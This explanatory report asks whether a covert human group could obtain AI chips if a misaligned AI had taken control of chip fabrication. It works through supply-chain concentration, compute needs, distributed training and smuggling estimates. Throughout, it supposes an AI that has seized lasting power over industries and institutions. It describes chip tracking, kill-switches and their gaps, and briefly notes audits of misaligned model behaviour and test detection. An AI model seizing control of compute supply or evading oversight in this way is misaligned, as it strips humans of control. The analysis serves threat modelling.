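# Acquiring AI accelerators when an adversary controls semiconductor fabrication

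## What is the situation, and why do so few plants make AI chips?

AI accelerators, or AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading ones, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. TSMC depends on one maker of advanced lithography machines and three makers of memory. Most writing about this concentration is about trade policy, because the United States uses it to limit what China can buy. It also matters for a scenario in which humans have lost control of AI. If a misaligned AI controlled the leading chip plants, the lithography machines and the sale of chips, could people secretly working on a rival AI still get enough hardware?

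In this hypothetical scenario, a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, already has lasting power over the industries that make AI chips and over the institutions that might have restrained it. This report calls it the entrenched AI, or the adversary. It does not need to own the companies legally, as long as their managers, engineers and ordering systems do what it wants. A covert project, meaning a group that opposes the adversary, is trying to build or run a rival AI without being noticed. The group needs enough computing power to make the rival AI of some use against the adversary.

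Chips are the main obstacle because the other ingredients of an AI project are easier to copy or find. Trained models, written training methods and large collections of text can be stored on disks and copied, but chips cannot. Electricity comes from many suppliers, and a small group can generate its own. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs, but never to zero.

This report measures hardware in two units, the FLOP and the H100-equivalent. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition. An H100 chip has a rated peak of about 2,000 trillion FLOP a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that much AI work now uses. At that rate, one chip would perform roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Chips differ a lot in speed, so a plain count of them is misleading. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, therefore converts them into H100-equivalents by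 dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. One Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The conversion uses rated speeds and leaves out memory and the links between chips, so it is a rough guide to what a cluster can do.

### Three degrees of control

The adversary's grip could be looser or tighter, and the project's options depend heavily on which.

With *production control*, the adversary decides what the plants make and who receives the first delivery, but doesn't track the chips after that. The project can't order its own chips from the plants, but it can still buy them from someone who did, directly or through middlemen.

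With *supply control*, the adversary also runs distribution. It knows which buyer received each new chip and can forbid or punish resale. The project is left with the installed stock, meaning the chips already sold and still working, plus whatever it can make itself.

With *full control*, the adversary can also reach chips that are already installed, even those the project bought years earlier. It might use their firmware (the built-in software that starts a chip and governs its basic functions) or the networks the machines connect to, or it might physically search for the chips.

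People who design AI treaties have worked through the same problems from the enforcer's side. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight treaty proposals by purpose: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, or preventing misuse of chips already under supervision. The measures include chip registries, plant inspections, firmware that requires a licence, remote kill-switches, satellite surveillance and power-use monitoring. An adversary could use any of these, but its control would probably have gaps in practice. Firmware that needs an outside signal is less effective on a machine that never goes online (unless the chip stops working without the signal), and smaller hidden facilities are harder to find.

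### From design to data centre

An AI chip begins as a design. Nvidia is the best-known designer, and Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also design their own chips. Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million AI chips that these five companies shipped up to late 2025. About half of them were Nvidia's, and those chips supplied over 66 percent of the total computing capacity. Designers rely on specialised software, for which the think tank MacroPolo names two suppliers, Cadence and Synopsys. A covert project could in principle steal a finished design, which is a file, or draw up a simpler one, but it would have more trouble finding somebody to make the chip.

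Chips are made in a fab, a plant that builds up circuits on round slices of silicon called wafers. Each generation of the technology is called a process node and is named in nanometres. The names no longer measure any part of the circuit, but a smaller number still means denser and more efficient chips. Current AI chips use nodes of 3 to 5 nm, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC accounts for about 90 percent of the world's advanced-node production.

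The 2026 figures suggest that TSMC's lead is growing. In the second quarter, TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of the foundry market, the business of making chips to other companies' designs, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Those shares cover both old and new nodes, including cheap chips for cars and appliances. MacroPolo counts only TSMC and Samsung as able to manufacture at scale at 5 nm and below.

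Owning the machines doesn't guarantee a usable product, because some of the chips on every wafer are defective. The share that work is the yield. For example, a standard wafer has room for about sixty chips the size of an H100. If forty of them work, the yield is 67 percent, and the maker must spread the wafer's whole cost over those forty. TSMC does not publish its real yields, so outside figures are estimates. A newcomer with the right machines but a poor yield would use many wafers to make few working chips.

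The hardest step to reproduce in a fab is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on the wafer with light. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, can reach 7 nm by exposing the same layer several times. For finer nodes the industry uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and only the Dutch company ASML has ever made a commercial one. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) suggests why: each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML draws on a network of 5,100 suppliers. ASML also has 98.7 percent of the market for immersion DUV, the type that can reach 7 nm, so chipmakers that use the older technology still largely depend on ASML.

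China has the strongest motive to break ASML's monopoly, and a state budget for the attempt. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put Chinese lithography output at five machines a year against ASML's 130, and described an EUV prototype that had yet to produce a chip. In the autumn, a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. A light source is only one part of a lithography machine, and the experts Jo (2026) consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubted that China could develop a viable machine within the next decade. Low and colleagues similarly take the late 2030s as the starting point for any estimate of commercial-scale Chinese EUV.

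The processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, and without it most modern AI chips would sit idle much of the time. Three companies make practically all of it. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports rounded Counterpoint Research figures for the second quarter of 2026, when SK hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent.

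Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimated that memory made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs by the end of 2025. All three HBM suppliers were effectively sold out, and some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's expansion, including its EUV machines. ASML's monopoly on these machines therefore matters for memory too. An adversary that controlled ASML could influence how fast HBM output grew, even without controlling the memory makers.

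Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one working unit. The main method is TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which sets the pieces side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, with much denser and shorter connections than ordinary packaging allows. Many companies do ordinary packaging, but TSMC had no rival of comparable scale or yield in advanced packaging when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote. That has begun to change. *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* (Liu, 2026) reported in August that Google's TPU will use EMIB, a competing method from Intel. TrendForce still expects TSMC's newest version of CoWoS to remain the mainstream choice until at least 2028 because it is more mature and has a better yield, according to *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？* (蘇, 2026). With Intel as a second supplier, the adversary would need to control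 two companies instead of one, which changes the problem little.

After packaging, many more firms are involved. Dell, Supermicro, Foxconn, Quanta and others can assemble chips into servers, which also need circuit boards, power supplies and cooling. The servers go to cloud companies, AI developers, universities and resellers around the world. Google and Amazon are partly an exception, because they design chips mainly for their own data centres, and few of those chips reach an open market. An adversary that controlled only the plants would lose track of other companies' chips at about this stage, so it would control production without controlling who gets the chips.

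The adversary would have been able to observe each chip for months before it shipped. Epoch AI estimates that the processor leaves the wafer line about sixteen weeks before the finished chip ships and is packaged about eight weeks before.

Huawei's Ascend chips, roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, come from separate Chinese plants outside this system because US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC. An adversary that wanted to control all AI chip production would have to hold those plants as well. They are not fully independent, since China can expand its 7 nm production only with DUV machines that it imports under Dutch licence.

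### Why the number stays small

AI chips have been scarce and expensive for years, which would normally attract competitors. Few have appeared because a newcomer needs more than money. According to MacroPolo, an EUV machine costs over $150 million and takes about 18 months to build. *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (Euronews, 2026) reports that ASML warned in October that its planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028. Newcomers also need experience, which builds up slowly on production lines. ASML had early EUV tools from 2006, but commercial production with them began only in 2019, after years of joint work by ASML and chipmakers.

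SK hynix told investors that its advantages in yield and quality "cannot be replicated in a short period of time". The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and Samsung's share of HBM revenue jumped from 21 to 33 percent in a single quarter. But Samsung has made memory for decades, so its gain shows how quickly share can shift among the three companies already in the market, not that a new company could catch up quickly.

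Existing manufacturers can also expand quickly. According to estimates that Epoch AI uses, TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. An adversary that held the plants could keep adding to its own computing power while the project acquired whatever chips it could.

Because so few companies are involved in making AI chips, whoever controls them can easily control the supply, and everyone else will struggle to get chips any other way. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing about treaties, argue that there are so few fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers that an enforcer could track every new AI chip or, if necessary, stop production altogether. Their analysis is purely technical and leaves out legal, commercial and diplomatic friction, which is a serious gap for a treaty but matters much less for an adversary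 that already controls the companies and governments. They also judge that a secret fab cannot make frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and too complex. They expect this judgement to weaken as the amount of computing needed for dangerous capabilities falls, since simpler chips from simpler plants might then be enough. This matters a great deal for the covert project, which may not need frontier chips at all.

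AI chips also take up a much larger share of some parts of the supply chain than others. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four big American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. The other wafers went into phones, PCs and network equipment. A secret order for AI processors might therefore pass as an order for one of those products, at least if the adversary wasn't examining the designs. An order for HBM or CoWoS would be harder to disguise, because almost everyone who buys them is making AI chips.

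### Where the evidence comes from

Very little published work addresses this question directly. Writing on loss of control is mostly about prevention and seldom covers how a group might equip itself afterwards. The answer has to come from related subjects: the smuggling of AI chips under US export controls, estimates of how many chips exist and how long they last, research on hidden malicious changes to hardware, the performance of older process nodes, countries' attempts to build chip industries under embargo, and treaty proposals.

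None of these comparisons is exact, and they mostly make the project look easier than it would be. Smugglers have had to get past customs officers who saw some of the paperwork for some of the shipments, while the adversary would have the factory's own records. Countries under embargo could build their plants in the open, with state money and thousands of engineers, which a secret group can't do. The treaty proposals make the project look harder in one respect, because they often assume that inspectors have a right of entry and that utilities hand over their data. An adversary that controlled the chip industry but little else might have neither advantage.

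## How many chips would a covert project need?

The number depends on how much computing the project has to do and how long it can wait for the result. The easiest part to work out is a training run, the long computation that produces a model:

*chips = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)*

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, or idle after a fault.

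An H100 has a rated peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers, the format that most training runs have used. At 40 percent utilisation it delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴, which over a year comes to 1.25 × 10²² FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 8,000 chip-years (one chip-year is one chip working for one year), and a run of 10²⁵ takes about 800. The project can trade chips against time:

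| Length of run | Chips for 10²⁵ FLOP | Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9,600 | 96,000 |
| 3 months | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| 1 year | 800 | 8,000 |
| 4 years | 200 | 2,000 |

Forty percent utilisation would be a good result for a secret group with improvised equipment. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, using the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and links between chips. At 15 percent, a 10²⁶ run needs more than 21,000 chip-years. Utilisation is lower still in reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage in which a model improves by trial and error, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts. Denain and Wu put it at 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix,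 so neither range is very reliable.

Training on 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones roughly doubles an H100's speed and so halves the number of chips needed, but it is harder to do well, and only one model in Denain and Wu's sample used it. H100-equivalents compare chips by their 8-bit speed. Because an H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, this measure overstates how fast a chip with a higher ratio can train in 16-bit. The ratio is 4.4 for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, according to Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a 16-bit run, a Rubin chip would therefore do less than half the work implied by its rating in H100-equivalents.

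### Why the leading companies have so many more

Runs of about this size now produce some of the best models in the world. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, adds that many took far less. It also reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The first version of Fable, Anthropic's largest public model, may be an exception, since Nesov guesses that it took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

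Eight thousand chips running for a year is a tiny amount of hardware by the standards of OpenAI or Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and Anthropic 1.19 million. Epoch AI based the OpenAI figure on the company's disclosed power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, which it converted into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a second estimate for OpenAI of 1.64 million, based on the company's reported spending on cloud computing. At 40 percent utilisation, OpenAI's chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days.

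About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference, or running finished models, for around a billion users. Most of the other half went to work that comes before a final training run: experiments at various scales, synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from), failed runs, and models that the company never released. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs for its released models accounted for 9.6 percent of that.

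These shares roughly account for the gap. Half of 1.74 million is 870,000, and a tenth of that is 87,000, enough for about eleven runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. This estimate is crude because the tenth comes from an earlier year and is a share of spending rather than FLOP, and because OpenAI had far fewer chips at the start of 2025 than at the end. Anthropic's spending gives a similar picture. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, a 10²⁶ run costs $105 million to $210 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

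A covert project would not have a billion users to serve, so it could drop most of the inference, but experiments would be harder to cut. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller than OpenAI and could learn from what the leaders had already tried, yet final runs accounted for only 22.6 percent of MiniMax's research computing and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's. At similar ratios, a project with a 10²⁵ final run would need 3,500 to 6,500 chip-years in all, compared with 800 for the final run alone. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are a small sample, and a group that wanted one model and no product line might need less. But budgeting only for the final run would leave no computing for experiments or failed attempts.

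### Falling requirements, and who benefits

Better training methods reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests from different years on a single scale and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, training a model of the same ability would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. The 8,000 chip-years would fall to about 1,300 and then 220.

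The rate may have risen since. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses an investigation by the evaluation group METR to argue that Anthropic's progress is already at least twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. METR found that the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026, but the growth in its models' scores on a broad index of capabilities had not sped up to match.

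If training methods improve steadily, a project could finish sooner by delaying its run, up to a point. A project with 1,000 H100s that starts now would need eight years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. If the compute required falls sixfold each year and the project waits eighteen months, the run would take less than seven months and finish about two years from now. In general, when requirements fall by a factor of *g* each year, no run should last longer than 1/ln(*g*) years, because starting later would finish it sooner. For sixfold progress, the limit is 6.7 months. The four-year row in the table above therefore makes sense only for a group whose methods are barely improving.

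That might well describe the covert project. Ideas now leak out of the leading companies through papers, gossip and people changing jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples: a small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. An entrenched AI would have no reason to publish, and the leaks would probably stop once it did the research itself. The project could still recruit people who had worked at the leading companies before the takeover, but this would be a one-time gain in knowledge.

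A covert project could also do its own research, which would require chips too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45. Under this model, if a project had 10,000 chips instead of a million and the same number of researchers, progress would be eight times slower, and a sixfold yearly gain would shrink to about 25 percent. If it also had a hundredth of the researchers, progress would be a hundred times slower overall. Nobody has tested the formula on a group that small, and AI models can do part of the labour, but it is hard to dispute that having fewer chips and researchers would slow progress.

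Another problem is that some methods save much compute only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a technique that gives a 1.1-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP and a fourfold saving at 10²⁵. A project that already knew about the technique would get most of the benefit in a 10²⁵ FLOP run, but one that had to discover it through small experiments might see a saving of only about 10 percent and abandon it.

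### Starting from a model that already exists

The project could start from an existing model. Several developers publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and anyone who saved a copy before the takeover would still have it. One older example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 320 chip-years by the formula above. A project with the weights would not need to repeat that training.

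Adapting such a model can take very little compute. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, and about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of R1's output are enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 32 billion parameters would need under 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could do in about three days. A model of this size distilled from R1 scored 72.6 percent on a competition-mathematics test, where R1 scored 79.8 percent, and 62.1 percent on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5 percent. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9 percent on the mathematics test.

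Distillation can't take a student much beyond its teacher, so the project would also need RL. Published results suggest that RL can greatly improve a model without changing its base. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5, according to 机器之心. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o3 scored 149. However, RL uses chips inefficiently, and somebody has to build a large set of practice tasks for it.

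A shortage of chips also creates a safety risk, which could matter most for this project because its aim is to build an AI that is not misaligned. A group short of chips would be tempted to apply a lot of RL to a small base model. Kaplan warns against that combination because hard optimisation magnifies any mistake in how the practice tasks assign rewards. In Anthropic's automated audits, misaligned behaviour fell as the base model grew, from a score of 3.19 for its smallest current model to 2.67 for its largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested.

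Open-weight models would also become outdated. The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by a fairly constant interval, but only because companies kept releasing new ones. After a takeover, those releases would stop, and the gap would widen as the adversary's models improved.

### Many small sites instead of one

Training is most efficient at a single large site, but such a site is also the easiest to find. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw 150 to 200 megawatts with their supporting equipment, or 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, twenty sites of 500 chips would each draw a megawatt or less, but it would be difficult to train one model across them.

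In ordinary training, each chip processes its own batch of text, and then they all exchange corrections to the model before the next step, which may come seconds later. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of corrections in 16-bit numbers is 200 gigabytes. Links inside a data centre can handle that. An internet connection of one gigabit a second would take 27 minutes for each exchange, and the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

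Low-communication methods, the best known of which is Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, make the exchange less frequent. Each site trains its own full copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and then the sites send one another only the net change and average the results. With 500 steps of ten seconds each, a site trains for 83 minutes between exchanges, so the same 27-minute transfer can run in the background. Compressing the changes to 4 bits would cut the transfer to about 7 minutes. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the training, and the waste tends to grow with the number of sites. Each site also needs enough memory to hold the whole model and its working data, which for 100 billion parameters means at least twenty H100s.

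The startup Prime Intellect has shown that this works at modest scale. In 2024 it trained a 10-billion-parameter model on about a hundred H100s across three continents, and in 2025 it used scattered machines for the RL stage of a 32-billion-parameter model. RL is well suited to this because separate sites can generate attempts without communicating with each other. But the 2024 run used only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and a 10²⁵ FLOP run is about 170 times larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) suggests that power shortages at single locations may push companies to split training runs between sites, in which case the project could use methods the companies had already developed.

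Splitting the chips across small sites doesn't remove the need for on-site technicians. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 500 chips would have one about every four days, and many repairs require someone to reseat a cable or clean an optical connector by hand. Each of twenty secret sites would need its own trusted technicians, and every extra person adds to the risk of a leak.

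### How much is enough?

None of this settles how capable the rival AI has to be. One view is that the project must match or nearly match the adversary's computing power. AI companies' experience offers some support for this. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI concluded that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably could not make up the difference through efficiency. The side with fewer chips can't count on having better ideas, since testing them takes chips. Either side can copy the other. Distillation narrows the gap severalfold, but probably not tenfold, and the side with more chips can keep its strongest models to itself.

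The covert project would be far worse off than those companies. Ten thousand chips are less than a hundredth of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's capacity had roughly quadrupled in each of the two preceding years. An adversary that controlled the chip plants could keep adding computing capacity. To match it, the project would need millions of chips and gigawatts of power, which no hidden group is going to have.

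Alternatively, the project may not need the best AI, only one that can do a particular job, such as finding a flaw in the adversary's systems of control or helping people understand what the adversary is doing. Epoch AI's essay is about commercial competition, where general ability matters, but Epoch accepts that the savings can be much larger for a narrow skill. Distillation reduced the pretraining needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on one mathematics benchmark, but only a few-fold on the graduate-level science questions.

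People who worry about secret projects under an AI treaty usually reason this way too, though they side against the covert project. In response to Kaplan's disclosure, backslashN asked whether unmonitored clusters might already be big enough to be dangerous, and another commenter concluded that covert projects are easier than the designers of one treaty plan had assumed. Nesov was less sure, arguing that if Fable took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a model of that level still takes 10²⁶ FLOP. These forum users were guessing at unpublished numbers, so their exchange is better evidence of how people reason about covert projects than of how big a dangerous cluster must be.

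A fixed capability may not stay sufficient, because the adversary can respond. If the job is to find a weakness in software, the adversary can run its own models on many more chips to search the same code and fix the weakness first. A model good enough to succeed in the first year might be useless in the third, and Cotra's evidence of accelerating research suggests the window is shorter. Other jobs, such as designing a vaccine, don't get harder as the adversary improves, unless the adversary is also redesigning the virus. A project that chose a job of this kind, or acted early, could succeed with a fixed amount of hardware. A covert project can't reach parity with the adversary, so its chances depend on such a job existing.

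### Low, middle and high requirements

Three round numbers cover most of the plausible range. The table's figures are based on H100s at 40 percent utilisation and a project that uses a fifth of its computing for the final run, close to MiniMax's share.

| Requirement | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Final run, at a fifth of the total | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5–2 MW |
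| Middle | 10,000 | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 15–20 MW |
| High | 100,000 or more | 1.25 × 10²⁷ or more | 2.5 × 10²⁶ or more | 150–200 MW or more |

A thousand chips are enough for a project that adapts open weights for a narrow purpose and runs the result. Generating a token takes about two FLOP for each parameter in use, and R1 uses 37 billion at a time, so a thousand H100s at 10 percent utilisation could produce about 1.3 million tokens a second. That is enough to run more than 20,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each, although long documents would reduce the number. At this scale, a project seeking a fixed capability has to choose one that is modest or already present in the published models.

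With 10,000 chips, the project could train its own model from scratch. The final run in the table would use slightly less compute than Llama 3's cluster would have supplied in its 54 days at the same utilisation. If the group were confident enough to skip nearly all the experiments, it could instead attempt a 10²⁶ run, which would occupy every chip for almost ten months. Good methods from before the takeover would help more than another few thousand chips.

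With 100,000 chips, a 10²⁶ run takes a month, which leaves the rest of the year for experiments, second attempts and running the model. The project could then do substantial research of its own and keep improving for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and 100,000 is only half a percent of that. OpenAI had about 100,000 in total at the end of 2023 and 17 times as many two years later.

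## How have AI chips been smuggled past export controls, and in what numbers?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have kept getting them in. This smuggling is the best available evidence on whether a covert project could buy chips through middlemen if the supplier refused to sell to it directly. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. A covert project could train its own model from scratch with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.5% of that total.

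### What the rules forbid

The earliest US controls applied to chipmaking equipment and to named companies such as Huawei, which the Commerce Department blacklisted in 2019. In October 2022 the department extended them to all chips above certain performance limits. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to China, which the government can refuse. Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just under the limits, including the H800. Commerce tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before Commerce required a licence for those too in April 2025.

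The rules have loosened since then, at least formally. The US lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, although China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. When Epoch AI reviewed the controls in April 2026, it was unsure how many more chips would reach China legally as a result.

By late 2026, the pressure had shifted to the countries that smuggled chips pass through. In November, Teoh reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) that possible new US controls were threatening Malaysia's data-centre boom. Bankers there said about half the financing deals for upcoming projects had stalled. By early December, the US had also blacklisted Speedmatrix, a Malaysian cloud company, according to *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian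 unit amid Nvidia controversy* (Malaysiakini, 2026).

The controls leave two large openings. Customers in many other countries can buy the same chips without a licence, so a smuggler needs only a believable buyer in one of them. Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay in a foreign data centre, which is generally legal if the customer is not on a sanctions list and the use is not prohibited. At a Senate hearing in December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Estimates of smuggling exclude rented chips.

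### Estimating a hidden trade

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's, roughly what the American company xAI had at the time. At the top of the interval, smugglers would have supplied more of China's AI computing power than legal imports and domestic factories combined.

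Epoch arrived at this figure by separately estimating how many chips were diverted from the legal supply chain and how many were resold to users in China. Every smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two estimates should give about the same total.

The diversion estimate starts from a list of publicly alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then adjusted for allegations that might be false or exaggerated and for cases that nobody had caught. In simplified form:

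*chips smuggled = chips in alleged cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected*

The last term, the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect, matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Suppose 130,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents arrived. If 80 percent of smuggling is detected, the true total is about 160,000. If 25 percent is detected, it is 520,000, and if 10 percent is detected, it is 1.3 million. These figures are only illustrative, but they are close to the results of Epoch's full simulation, which gave a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

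Epoch estimates a detection rate of 10 to 80 percent in its main text, with a median of 25 percent, though a footnote puts the upper end at 60 percent. It based the estimate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which have detection rates of 25 and 33 percent respectively. It expected chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender once can reveal years of earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught about as often as tax evaders.

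Super Micro and Megaspeed, described below, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of cases, and no court has yet tried either case.

The resale estimate starts from the market inside China rather than the detection rate. It multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds a share for buyers who import chips without a vendor. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 vendors selling between 204 and 12,000 chips each. With 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, near the logarithmic midpoints of those ranges, the total is 120,000 chips. Epoch thought about 82 percent of smuggled chips passed through such vendors, which would raise the total to about 146,000. But the low ends of both ranges give fewer than 8,000 chips and the high ends give 1.8 million, so this method is no more precise than the first. Over the two years, the method produced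 a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch averaged simulated results from the two methods, giving more weight to diversion. This narrowed the interval, which would be justified if the methods' errors were unrelated, but the methods share some evidence. Several smaller cases appear in both, and some of the servers that reporters saw on sale in China in 2025 may be the ones in the Super Micro indictment. The uncertainty range is therefore probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

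Two earlier estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of around 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used that figure as the starting point for an estimate that also covered 2025. The table gives the medians and 90 percent intervals as Epoch AI compiled them.

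| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

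The estimates differ more on computing power than on the number of chips, because Epoch assumed that smugglers carried newer models. It assumed that about half of the 2025 chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The Super Micro indictment and the *Financial Times*'s reporting on the Chinese market both support Epoch's assumption of newer models.

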